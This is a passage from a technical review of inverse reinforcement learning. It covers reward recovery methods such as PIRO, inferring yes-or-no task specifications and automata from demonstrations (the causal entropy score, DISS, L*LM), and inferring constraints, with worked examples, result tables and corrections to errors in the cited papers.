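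With the constant they derive, however, this rule never changes the reward, because the penalty for any change outweighs the possible gain in the surrogate. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the surrogate can rise by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $200\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The first term of $C$ alone is $2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, so with four actions the penalty is at least $80{,}000\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues say that $C$ is often too large and makes the updates excessively small, and note in a footnote that the bound may already peak at the old reward.

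Their practical algorithm, PIRO, uses a much smaller penalty that it adjusts as it goes, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. These are average scores over five runs under the true reward, with one demonstration per task, or ten for the robot hand:

| Task | Demonstrator | PIRO | Maximum-likelihood IRL | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 997 | 991 |
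| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 508 | 281 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 3,536 | 14 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | 254 | −251 | −9 | −594 |

PIRO roughly matches the demonstrator at running and does far better than the other methods in the maze, but it scores only a quarter as high as the demonstrator on the robot hand. It also takes 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 5 to 8 for AIRL. The Hopper scores are the weakest evidence because of termination bias.

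Chen and colleagues present these scores as results on both reward recovery and imitation, but a policy's score under the true reward measures only imitation. In a grid of 49 cells, the reward they learned looked much like the true one. They also learned a reward in a simulated moon landing and reused it after adding wind, and the lander usually landed successfully.

In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) train an agent before it sees any demonstrations. The agent trains in a simulator by choosing states it has rarely visited and learning to reach them. A second network learns to predict which goal the agent was pursuing from one of the agent's own trajectories. Given a single demonstration, the agent uses this network to predict the goal and then goes to the predicted goal without further training.

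They assume a maximum entropy demonstrator whose reward depends on a goal state $g$, so that

$$P(g \mid \tau) \propto P(g)\, e^{R_g(\tau) - \log Z_g}$$

where $R_g(\tau)$ is the trajectory's return for goal $g$ and $Z_g$ is the sum that makes the trajectory probabilities add up to one. $Z_g$ is large for goals that are easy to reach. Suppose a demonstration earns a return of 2 for either of two equally common goals, but $\log Z_g$ is 1.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The evidence favours the second by $e^{1.3}$, or 3.7 to 1, because many trajectories would have done well on the first by accident. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method that ignores $Z_g$ can infer the wrong policy. Their network learns to allow for $Z_g$ because it trains on trajectories whose goals the agent already knows.

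They again use the 2008 formula to model trajectories, so in general their derivation holds only when the dynamics are deterministic. In their experiments, the method earned a larger fraction of the demonstrator's return than earlier methods did, and it lost less return when imitating ants trained to run, jump and flip. The experiments tested imitation but did not check whether the inferred reward was right.

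Other recent work keeps exact planning and extends it to large populations. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, use the MCE model with a flexible reward built from similarities between situations. In their example, 85% of drivers choose the main road in light traffic but only 20% in heavy traffic. A reward that adds separate terms for congestion and route predicted that 48% would choose it in heavy traffic, while the flexible reward reproduced the drivers' policy with an error of 0.1%. This is a modest achievement because the flexible reward has 12 parameters and there are only eight combinations of congestion and route. Anahtarci et al. specified the drivers' policy directly, so there was no true reward to recover.

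*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* starts from a known reward in a model of malware with ten levels of severity. The demonstrators were optimal, and the fitted MCE policy differed from theirs by at most 0.14 in any action's probability. But this example could not have tested full reward recovery, because two of the features are proportional. One is the computer's own severity, and the other is that severity multiplied by the population average, which stays fixed at 0.317. The data therefore cannot separate their weights. Both population methods also assume known dynamics and exact statistics for the demonstrators.

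Language models are a natural next application because writing text is deterministic in the sense that these methods need. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next word, the next state is always the old text plus that word. However, AIRL's proof of reward recovery does not apply, because text does not meet the linking condition. Two texts are linked only if they are identical except for the last word. Conversations are also not deterministic, since the model does not choose the user's replies. Chen and colleagues list reward modelling for language models among the existing uses of IRL, but their experiments include no language model, and they leave aligning such models with human feedback to future work.

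## Scoring a yes-or-no task specification against demonstrations

The methods so far infer a reward function, but many tasks aren't stated as one. An instruction such as "recharge within ten moves and stay out of the lava" only divides trajectories into those that comply and those that don't. The task specification $\varphi$ is the set of trajectories that comply, and we assume they all last $\tau$ steps.

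The observer starts with a set of candidate specifications, which the literature calls a concept class and writes as $\Phi$. Given demonstrations $X$, the aim is to find the candidate with the highest posterior probability:

$$\varphi^* \in \arg\max_{\varphi \in \Phi}\; P(X \mid \varphi)\, P(\varphi)$$

The prior $P(\varphi)$ measures how plausible the candidate was before anyone saw the demonstrations, and $P(X \mid \varphi)$ is the likelihood, as it was for rewards. The demonstrations are unlabeled, so the observer doesn't know which succeeded. Some may have failed through bad luck or a poor choice.

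### Why infer a specification

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) use the example of a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot must reach a yellow tile to recharge, without touching red tiles, which are lava. If it steps on a blue tile, it gets wet and must dry off on a brown tile before recharging.

Whether the robot may enter a yellow tile therefore depends on where it has been, while an ordinary reward function depends only on the current step. A designer who knew the task could add a "wet" flag to the state, but an observer still inferring the task doesn't know which flags to add. Adding the whole history to the state would cover every case, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory.

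Specifications are also easier to combine than rewards. "Do both tasks" is the intersection of two sets of trajectories, so every trajectory in it completes both tasks. "Do at least one" is their union. Maximising the sum of two rewards doesn't guarantee that both tasks are completed. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for recharging and a penalty of 5 if it is wet when it recharges. A robot that maximises the total may skip the drying tile, because recharging while wet still gives it 5. A larger penalty would fix this case, but only if someone notices the problem.

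A learned reward can fail even on a single task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used maximum entropy IRL to learn a reward for recharging while avoiding lava. An agent that maximised this reward with a discount factor of 0.69 behaved correctly in the original grid, but when they removed one charging tile, it crossed lava to reach another. At that discount factor, arriving four steps sooner makes a recharge worth 4.4 times as much, so a shortcut can outweigh a fixed penalty. The researchers acknowledge that a different discount factor could prevent this, but someone would have to find it by hand. Under the specification, any trajectory through lava fails, regardless of its length.

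The same specification can also apply in a new environment. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), a robot had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first, and avoid coral. From 1,000 traces, the algorithm learned an automaton, a machine with a few internal states that track progress through the task. The researchers then moved the fish onto the route to the shipwreck. Using the same automaton, the planner produced a route that visited the fish first. The test was easy because the true automaton had generated the traces.

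Some goals, such as "run as fast as possible", don't fit a yes-or-no format because they have no threshold for success. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest replacing this one with "win the race", which also makes a runner hurry if every extra moment brings a risk of losing. A specification also treats all failures alike, so once the robot has touched lava, it has no reason to climb out. A reward machine, an automaton that assigns numerical rewards as the history unfolds, can distinguish between failures. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) presents a way to infer one from behaviour, but it assumes that the demonstrator's policy is optimal.

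### From a specification to action probabilities

In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2020) obtain the likelihood from the MCE model. They give a trajectory a reward of 1 at the end if it satisfies the candidate and 0 otherwise. Because this reward depends on the whole trajectory, they treat every history $\xi_t$ (everything that has happened up to step $t$) as a separate state. The histories form a tree that branches whenever the agent chooses an action or the environment responds.

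Soft value iteration then runs backwards from the ends of the branches. Write $\varphi(\xi)$ for 1 if the trajectory satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise, and let $\beta$ be the rationality coefficient:

$$V(\xi_\tau) = \beta\,\varphi(\xi_\tau)$$

From there the algorithm works as before, averaging over the environment's responses and taking a log-sum-exp over the agent's choices, and it produces a policy $\pi_\varphi(a \mid \xi_t)$. (The paper's prose has these two operations the wrong way round, but its equations are right.)

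The only unknown is $\beta$. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia choose it so that the policy succeeds at an assumed rate $p$, such as the fraction of the demonstrations that satisfy the candidate. They can find it by trial and error because raising $\beta$ never lowers the success rate. To see why, take two coefficients $\beta_1 < \beta_2$, and suppose that their policies have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and causal entropies $H_1$ and $H_2$. Each policy is the best one for its own coefficient, so

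$$\beta_1 p_1 + H_1 \ge \beta_1 p_2 + H_2, \qquad \beta_2 p_2 + H_2 \ge \beta_2 p_1 + H_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta_2 - \beta_1)(p_2 - p_1) \ge 0$, so $p_2$ is at least $p_1$. Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022), in *Specifications from Demonstrations*, describes a search that doubles $\beta$ until the success rate passes the target, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer.

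The score compares the probability of the demonstrated actions under this policy with their probability under random choice:

$$\text{score}(\varphi) = \sum_{\xi \in X} \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\varphi(a_t \mid \xi_t)}{1/|A|}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions. A score of zero means the candidate predicts the actions no better than random choice. The trivial specification "true", which accepts every trajectory, always scores zero. If all candidates have the same prior probability, the method selects the one with the highest score.

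### An example with one choice

Suppose the demonstrator makes a single choice between two actions. Action $a$ completes the task with probability 0.9 and action $b$ with probability 0.2, and the assumed success rate is 0.8. The policy has to satisfy

$$0.9\,\pi(a) + 0.2\,\big(1 - \pi(a)\big) = 0.8$$

so $\pi(a) = 6/7 \approx 0.857$. The search for $\beta$ reaches the same answer. The success rate is 0.67 at $\beta = 1$, 0.76 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.86 at $\beta = 4$, so the target lies between 2 and 4, and halving the interval leads to $\beta \approx 2.56$.

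An observer now sees the demonstrator choose $a$ and fail. The score is $\ln\big((6/7)/(1/2)\big) \approx +0.54$, so this failure is evidence that the demonstrator was attempting the task. A success with $a$ would have scored the same, because the demonstrator controls only the choice. Choosing $b$ scores $\ln\big((1/7)/(1/2)\big) \approx -1.25$, even if it succeeds.

People reason this way too. Someone who watches a robot head for a charger and slip into lava on the way will usually guess that it was trying to recharge and avoid the lava, although it did neither.

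### The non-causal score

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' earlier method used the 2008 formula instead. It multiplies the dynamics by $e^{\lambda\varphi(\xi)}$, where the number $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$. Since $\varphi(\xi)$ is only ever 0 or 1, all successful trajectories get the same factor relative to random behaviour, and so do all failed ones. Let $\tilde p$ be the probability that random actions satisfy the specification. The total probability of success has to be $p$, so the factors are

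$$\frac{P(\xi \mid \varphi)}{P_{\text{random}}(\xi)} = \begin{cases} p/\tilde p & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\[4pt] (1-p)/(1-\tilde p) & \text{if it doesn't}\end{cases}$$

The formula is algebraically sound because the probabilities sum to $\tilde p \cdot p/\tilde p + (1-\tilde p)(1-p)/(1-\tilde p) = 1$, and successes account for $p$ of that total.

In the example, random choice succeeds with probability $(0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55$. The two scores are:

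| What the observer sees | Causal score | Non-causal score |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, success | +0.54 | +0.37 |
| $a$, failure | +0.54 | −0.81 |
| $b$, success | −1.25 | +0.37 |
| $b$, failure | −1.25 | −0.81 |

The causal score depends only on the choice, while the non-causal score depends only on the outcome. For any demonstrator who does better than random, $p$ exceeds $\tilde p$, so every success raises the task's non-causal score and every failure lowers it. With $p$ fixed, a failure lowers the score more for a hard task than for an easy one, because $1 - \tilde p$ is larger.

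The cause is the same overestimate of lucky outcomes that distorts the 2008 formula's results on the risky path. The formula gives action $a$ a total probability of 0.68, but it assumes that $a$ succeeds 97% of the time instead of 90%, and that action $b$ succeeds 45% of the time instead of 20%. An agent that chose $a$ with probability 0.68 would succeed 67% of the time, not the assumed 80%.

As with rewards, the two scores agree when the dynamics are deterministic. The non-causal score takes much less computation because it depends only on the number of successful demonstrations and $\tilde p$, which a computer can estimate by simulating random actions. In the coloured grid, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave five demonstrations of the full task to a robot that could already recharge and avoid lava. The missing requirement, "don't recharge while wet", ranked first among 930 candidates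 under the non-causal score.

### Keeping the tree of histories small

Computing the causal score requires the policy at every history, and the tree of histories is enormous. With four moves per step and two possible outcomes per move, ten steps produce $8^{10}$ trajectories, or about a billion.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia shrink the tree with a binary decision diagram, a compact way to store a function of yes-or-no variables. They first encode the robot's moves and slips as bits. Choosing among four moves takes two bits per step. A slip with probability 1/32 takes five more, each a fair coin flip, and the robot slips if all five come up tails. Ten steps therefore take 70 bits, which determine whether the trajectory satisfies the specification.

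Two rules then reduce the tree without changing the function. One merges identical subtrees, and the other removes any node whose branches all lead to the same subtree. For example, a robot that touches lava on its third move has failed whatever happens next, so everything below that point collapses into a single "no". Every other way of touching lava leads to the same "no".

The soft values need a small correction wherever the diagram skips a node. The log-sum-exp of four equal values exceeds each of them by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so a skipped move adds 1.39 to the value. A skipped coin flip adds nothing, because the average of equal values is that value. The robot in the lava has seven moves left, so its soft value is $7 \ln 4 \approx 9.70$. It moves at random from then on, and the rest of its trajectory doesn't raise or lower the score.

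The bits in the decision diagram have to stay in the order in which events happen. Reordering them, as programmers often do to save space, could put a coin flip ahead of a choice that was made before it, and the policy could then depend on a flip that hasn't happened yet.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove a limit on the size of the diagram. Let $q$ be the number of coin flips per step, $|S|$ the number of states, and $|S_\varphi|$ the number of states of a monitor, which is an automaton that reads the trajectory and keeps track of whether it satisfies the specification. Then

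$$\text{nodes} \;\le\; \tau\,\big(\log_2 |A| + q\big) \cdot |S|\,|S_\varphi|\,|A|\,2^q$$

The first part counts the bits, and the rest limits how many situations the diagram must distinguish at each bit. Doubling the number of steps doubles this bound but squares the size of the tree.

In an 8 by 8 version of the coloured grid, a monitor for the full task needs five states, one for failure and four for the combinations of wet or dry and recharged or not. With ten steps, the bound on the diagram's size is about 2.9 million nodes, but the actual diagram had 577.

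Most of the saving comes from the monitor. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that anyone who knew the monitor could run soft value iteration on a table, here with 12,800 entries, one for each combination of time step, grid cell, action and monitor state. The diagram's advantage is that it finds the necessary distinctions automatically and merges many of them.

The method can still be slow when a task needs a lot of memory. A monitor for "make the same five moves twice" must store which of the $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible five-move sequences the robot made first. With ten moves, there are over a million possible sequences.

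The fixed length is a milder restriction. If every step has a 5% chance of ending the episode, 90 steps cover more than 99% of episodes. In general, if the chance of ending at each step is $c$ and the acceptable fraction of longer episodes is $\varepsilon$, the number of steps needed is $\ln \varepsilon / \ln(1-c)$. The formula printed in the paper, $\ln(\varepsilon/(1-c))$, is a mistake, since it gives a negative number here.

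### The gridworld test

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the score on an 8 by 8 grid where a robot had a 1/32 chance of slipping left on each move. Its task was to recharge within ten steps, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging if it got wet. The observer had six demonstrations, five of which satisfied the task. In the sixth, the robot kept slipping left and could not dry off in time.

Some of the successful demonstrations went through the water, even though the robot then had to dry off. The wet route was the best one because a slip to the left on the dry route could put the robot in the lava. An observer who ignores the risk of slipping cannot explain that choice.

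The researchers scored eight candidates. For each one, they tuned $\beta$ so that the policy's success rate matched the fraction of demonstrations that satisfied it:

| Candidate | Score | Nodes in diagram | Time to build (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything ("true") | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Avoid lava | −22 | 1,797 | 1.5 |
| Recharge in time | 5 | 1,628 | 1.2 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 | 850 | 1.6 |
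| Avoid lava and recharge in time | 4 | 523 | 1.9 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 | 1,913 | 1.5 |
| Recharge in time and don't recharge while wet | 15 | 1,842 | 2.0 |
| All three (the true task) | 27 | 577 | 1.6 |

The true task scored highest despite the failed demonstration, with a lead of 12 over the runner-up. With equal priors, that lead makes the true task about 160,000 times as probable as the runner-up if the logarithms are natural, and about 4,000 times if they are base 2.

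The scores of the parts don't add up to the score of the whole. "Avoid lava" scores −22 alone, but adding it to the other two requirements raises the score from 15 to 27. A robot whose only task was to avoid lava would have no reason to visit a charger, and would probably keep well away from the lava instead of passing near it. This complicates learning a task one part at a time, because two of the three requirements score worse than random behaviour when the observer tests them separately against demonstrations of the full task.

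A second test used a single demonstration, in which the robot failed. The researchers allowed 15 steps and set the success rate to 0.9. The causal score made the true task more than three times as likely as "avoid lava", "recharge" or "true". The non-causal score ranked "true" first, followed by "avoid lava" (−2.83), "recharge" (−3.16) and the true task (−3.17).

That order follows from the formula. A failure scores $\log\big(0.1/(1-\tilde p)\big)$, which can't be below $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$ in natural logarithms, so these figures must use base 2. They then imply that random actions would avoid lava 29% of the time, recharge 11% of the time and complete the full task 10% of the time. The non-causal score therefore ranked the candidates purely by how easily random actions would satisfy them. The true task came last by less than 1% in likelihood, so the comparison with "true" is more informative.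 In that comparison, under the non-causal model, the failure was strong evidence against a task that the robot was visibly attempting.

### Success rates that no policy can reach

The score depends on the assumed success rate, and no policy can achieve some rates. In the example with one choice, the highest possible success rate is 90%. But a demonstrator who chooses $a$ ten times will succeed all ten times with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, and the observer would then estimate a success rate of 100%. Repeatedly doubling $\beta$ would never raise the policy's success rate to 100%, so the search would not end unless the programmer had set a limit.

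Targets close to the limit are also a problem, because one bad choice could outweigh several good ones. With a target of 0.89 instead of 0.8, the predicted probability of $b$ falls from 0.14 to 0.014, and a single choice of $b$ scores −3.56 instead of −1.25.

Vazquez-Chanlatte recommends setting the success rate by hand when there are few demonstrations and estimating it from the data when there are many. Another option is to use Ziebart and colleagues' correction for feature matching, which replaces the observed outcomes with their expected values under the assumed dynamics. Suppose $a$ succeeds with probability 0.9 and $b$ with probability 0.2. If the demonstrator chooses $a$ nine times and $b$ once, and all ten attempts succeed, the raw success rate is 1. The corrected rate is $(9 \times 0.9 + 0.2)/10 = 0.83$, which a policy can reach by choosing $a$ 90% of the time.

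The choice of rate may have changed the result of the gridworld test. In a 2019 version of the paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia set the rate to 90% for every candidate, and "avoid lava and recharge in time" scored 20 while the true task scored 19. Duplicating two of the demonstrations in which the robot dried off put the true task ahead. The published version took each candidate's rate from the data, and the two scores were 4 and 27.

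According to the 2019 version, every demonstration satisfied "avoid lava and recharge in time". To match this, a model would need a success rate of 100%, which is almost certainly impossible because of the risk of slipping. A model tuned towards 100% gives a high probability to nearly perfect choices and a low probability to the less careful routes that some demonstrations took. This could explain the fall from 20 to 4, although the two versions may also differ in other ways.

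### Tasks and their opposites

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also argue that almost any two reward values would work as well as 1 and 0. If success pays $u$ and failure pays $v$, the expected reward is

$$u\,p + v\,(1-p) = v + (u - v)\,p$$

They say that this determines $p$ unless $u$ and $v$ are both zero, and Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis repeats the condition. The correct condition is that $u$ and $v$ differ. If both are 1, every policy has an expected reward of 1, so matching it gives no information about how often the demonstrator succeeds.

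The claim is right when the rewards for success and failure differ, because matching the expected reward is then the same as matching the success rate. The policy stays the same and only the coefficient changes. In the example with one choice, rewarding success with 10 and failure with −5 lowers $\beta$ from 2.56 to 0.17.

The values can even be 0 for success and 1 for failure, with a negative coefficient. The most random policy that succeeds five times in six is also the most random policy that fails one time in six. If the observer estimates each candidate's success rate from the demonstrations, a task and its opposite therefore always get the same score. In the gridworld test, "fail at the task" would also have scored 27, because the observer would have assumed that the demonstrator was trying to fail and managed it only once in six attempts.

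The non-causal score has the same symmetry when the observer estimates the success rate this way. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the symmetry by ruling out any candidate specification that the demonstrator satisfied less often than random actions would. The causal score needs a similar rule or a success rate fixed in advance.

### Hand-picked candidates

The researchers chose all eight candidates in the gridworld test. Apart from "true", each was a combination of the three requirements that made up the real task. The test therefore shows that the score can identify the right answer in a short list that contains it, but not what would happen if the list left it out or included thousands of plausible alternatives.

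A larger list of candidates makes the prior more important, because the likelihood alone favours memorisation. Suppose there are no slips, and one candidate accepts only the six recorded trajectories. A demonstrator who always satisfied it would produce each of them with probability 1/6. Each ten-move demonstration would score $10 \ln 4 - \ln 6 \approx 12.1$, for a total of about 72. This candidate fits the demonstrations extremely well but is useless for predicting anything else.

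Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave the choice of prior open, but call a good one essential for avoiding this kind of overfitting. Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis mentions one natural approach, giving shorter descriptions a higher prior probability. If every extra bit halves the prior, a list of 60 moves at two bits each lowers the log posterior by $120 \ln 2 \approx 83$. This is more than the 72 the list gains in log likelihood, so the list scores lower than "true", which takes almost no bits to describe.

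A prior of this kind can compare candidate specifications but doesn't produce them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left the problem of finding candidates to later work, and *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) uses the MCE likelihood to guide the search for them.

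## Searching for the specification, and inferring constraints

The causal score can rank candidate specifications, but there are far too many to score one by one. Suppose the candidates are automata with four internal states that read the colours of four kinds of tile. Each state has a next state for each colour, which gives $4^{16}$ combinations, and there are 16 ways to choose which states count as success. Renaming the states produces at most six copies of each automaton, so at least 11 billion distinct automata remain. Building the diagram for the true task in the gridworld test took 1.6 seconds. At that rate, scoring them all would take more than 500 years.

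Gradient descent can't search the set of specifications directly, because a specification, unlike a reward weight, can't change by a small amount. According to *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, most earlier methods either worked through a list of candidates or made random changes to the current candidate and kept the improvements.

### When the prior decides the answer

The method in that paper, known as DISS, looks for the specification with the lowest energy:

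$$U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) + \theta\, h(\varphi), \qquad h(\varphi) = -\ln P(X \mid \varphi)$$

The size is the number of bits in a binary description of the specification, and $h$ is the surprise of the demonstrations $X$ under the MCE policy for that specification. The posterior probability is proportional to $e^{-U}$, so each extra bit divides the prior by $e$, which is slightly harsher than halving it. The weight $\theta$ was 1 in the experiments.

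With only one or two demonstrations, the prior can determine which specification is selected. Suppose one candidate is 10 bits longer than another but makes the single demonstration $e^8$ (about 3,000) times as probable. The shorter candidate ranks higher if $\theta$ is 1. Raising $\theta$ to 2, or adding a second, equally informative demonstration, would put the longer one ahead.

The choice of description language can also change how candidate tasks are ranked. DISS describes an automaton by listing only the transitions that change its state, so a colour that never changes the state adds nothing to the description's length. This favours tasks that ignore most colours.

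### How DISS searches

In the paper's main example, a robot on the coloured grid slips into water and visits a drying tile before continuing. If its task were only to avoid lava and recharge, this detour would be surprising, because there was a more direct route to a charger. The detour would make sense if the task counted the direct route as a failure.

DISS automates this reasoning by repeating four steps:

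1. Choose a small automaton that agrees with all the labelled paths collected so far. At first there are none.
2. Compute the MCE policy for that automaton and the surprise of the demonstrations.
3. Find a path that starts like a demonstration, then departs from it, and would make the demonstrations less surprising if its label changed from success to failure or the reverse.
4. Add that path to the collection with its new label.

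Nobody supplies these labels. They are the algorithm's own guesses about which paths the task must accept or reject.

The third step uses a gradient after all. DISS takes every prefix of the demonstrations and combines all the ways of departing from the demonstrations at that point into a single soft value, $V_k$. These values are enough to calculate the probability of every demonstrated action, so the surprise is a smooth function of them. Its gradient is

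$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial V_k} = \sum_{\text{demonstrated actions}} (p_{ik} - p_{jk})$$

where $i$ is the prefix just before an action, $j$ is the prefix just after it, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the policy, starting from $i$, departs from the demonstrations at $k$.

Suppose that the wet robot has two options. The direct route certainly reaches the charger in time, and the detour through the drying tile does so with probability 0.9. With a rationality coefficient of 10, as in the experiments, and ignoring later choices, the two options have values of 10 and 9. The policy takes the detour with probability 0.27, so the demonstrated detour has a surprise of 1.31. The gradient of the surprise with respect to the direct route's value is 0.73, which is positive, so lowering that value would reduce the surprise. Labelling the direct route a failure lowers its value to 0, which raises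 the probability of the detour above 0.999.

A negative gradient requires the opposite change. It typically arises just after a demonstrated action that looks too risky under the current candidate. DISS then takes a path that continues from that point and fails under that candidate, and labels it a success.

The improvement in fit must outweigh the increase in description length. In this example the surprise falls by 1.31, so with $\theta = 1$ the new automaton has a lower energy only if its description is at most one bit longer. A demonstration with several such detours could justify a larger automaton.

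DISS chooses the point of departure at random, favouring points with large gradients. The printed formula has a minus sign that would favour small gradients, which contradicts the paper's explanation. A logic solver then lists the 20 smallest automata that fit the labels, and DISS picks one at random, favouring smaller ones. Since some guesses will be wrong, DISS sometimes accepts a worse candidate, more readily early in the search, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the best found so far.

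Duplicate actions can mislead the search. If two actions available at the end of a successful demonstration have the same effect, the gradient may point toward specifications in which the undemonstrated action fails. Because the actions are duplicates, those specifications would probably count the demonstration as a failure too. The proposed remedy is to treat all actions as equivalent until a candidate specification gives them different values.

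### Two demonstrations on a grid

The researchers tested DISS on a grid like the earlier gridworld, with the same three requirements, except that slips pushed the robot down instead of left. In one test, DISS received two complete demonstrations and could choose any automaton over the four colours. In the other, it received one unfinished demonstration and the information that the task included recharging and avoiding lava.

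In the first test, the energy dropped sharply at around round 15, when the search inferred that touching lava is a permanent failure. In the second, DISS found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In both tests it found better candidates than either listing automata from the smallest up or running DISS with departure points chosen without the gradient. DISS took 542 seconds in the first test, compared with 617 for listing and 764 for random departure points. In the second, it took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for listing and 464 for random departure points.

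The learned automata included the drying rule but differed from the true task in other ways. Many had exactly the same energy because no path the robot could produce in the 15 steps allowed distinguished them. The researchers also simplified the search by ignoring white tiles and merging repeated colours, which biases it towards automata that don't count.

In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with a language model as a second source of labels. The model received a written description of the task and could answer only "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions such as whether "red, red, blue" would be acceptable. DISS still supplied its guesses, and the learner looked for a small automaton that fitted both sets of labels.

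Without the language model, no run reached an energy as low as the true automaton's before the rounds ran out. So DISS, which had beaten simpler searches in 2021, did not reliably find the best answer even on this small grid. When the language model answered up to 32 questions per round, the energy tended to fall as the number of questions rose, and many runs found exactly the right automaton. The demonstrations still mattered, because the search needed 5 to 15 rounds even when the description included all three rules.

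Allowing Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a weak model by current standards, to answer "unsure" helped considerably. Without that option, it often reasoned that it didn't know and then invented an answer, which added unnecessary rules to the automaton. When asked to write the whole automaton at once, it produced a seemingly random structure. In a sample exchange, it checked only one rule per question. Its answers there were acceptable, but a model that checked only whether the robot had recharged would also accept recharging while wet.

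### Constraints as missing rules

The search is easier when the observer already knows the reward and only needs to find which states or actions the demonstrator has to avoid. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a general driving model that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. If drivers who want to arrive quickly never exceed 100 km/h on a certain road, that road probably has a speed limit.

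They use the 2008 maximum entropy formula. A constraint $C$ removes every trajectory that breaks it, and the remaining probabilities grow to fill the gap. If the removed trajectories had a total probability of $m$, and none of the $N$ demonstrations is among them, then

$$\frac{P(X \mid C)}{P(X \mid \text{no constraint})} = \Big(\frac{1}{1-m}\Big)^N$$

A constraint that removes 30% of the expected behaviour makes ten demonstrations that satisfy it about 35 times as probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the largest share of the expected behaviour while allowing every demonstration.

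Taken literally, this rule would forbid every state and action that the demonstrator didn't use. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, each on a single state, action or feature, and stopping when the improvement becomes small. At each step they add the constraint that removes the most remaining probability. They prove that after $i$ steps, this greedy method has removed at least a fraction

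$$1 - \Big(\frac{i-1}{i}\Big)^i$$

of the probability that the best set of $i$ constraints would remove. The fraction is 75% for two constraints and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%.

This guarantee allows the greedy set to fit the demonstrations much worse than the best set. If the best three constraints remove 80% of the probability, the greedy three might remove only 56%. Each demonstration would then be about 2.2 times as probable under the best set as under the greedy set, and ten demonstrations together would be about 2,500 times as probable. The theorem also doesn't show that either set contains the real constraints.

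The stopping rule determines which constraints the method can find. Each new constraint must improve the average log probability of a demonstration by more than a threshold, usually 0.1. A constraint that removes a fraction $m$ of the expected trajectories improves it by $-\ln(1-m)$, so $m$ must be more than about 9.5%. This explains why, on the 9 by 9 grid, the method found several true constraints from 100 demonstrations but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left. The goal was to the right, so an agent would rarely have made that move even without the ban.

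The threshold does not depend on the number of demonstrations, which makes small samples risky. If 20% of unconstrained trajectories would cross a certain cell, there is an 11% chance that ten demonstrations all miss it, and the method could then infer that the cell is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry found that with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints fitted the data closely but many were false.

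They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, after learning the reward from people crossing the same space without it. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of the cells inside it and forbade three cells outside it.

### Constraints in a random world

The 2008 formula suits deterministic environments, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the most studied approaches to finding constraints in them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) replaced it with the MCE model. Forbidding an action lowers the soft value of the starting state and, on average, raises the log likelihood of each demonstration by the same amount. One backward pass can calculate this change for every candidate constraint.

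When actions have random outcomes, an agent can't always avoid a dangerous state. McPherson and colleagues therefore forbid an action only if its chance of leading to the dangerous state exceeds a limit. They propose setting this limit to the highest chance the demonstrator accepted, but in their test they fixed every limit at 25%. The simulated agent moved in its chosen direction 90% of the time and in each of the seven others about 1.4% of the time, so the limit only separated deliberate moves from slips. The first five constraints the method found were correct. The sixth was wrong and lay on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, and the method missed the true constraints beyond that area.

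*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) extended the causal approach to continuous states and actions. Its method learns a cost for each feature instead of banning states outright. The policy maximises the known reward plus entropy minus these costs. A feature's cost rises if the policy collects more of it than the demonstrators do. Costs can never go below zero, so they can discourage behaviour but can't add new goals. A neural network can also learn the features.

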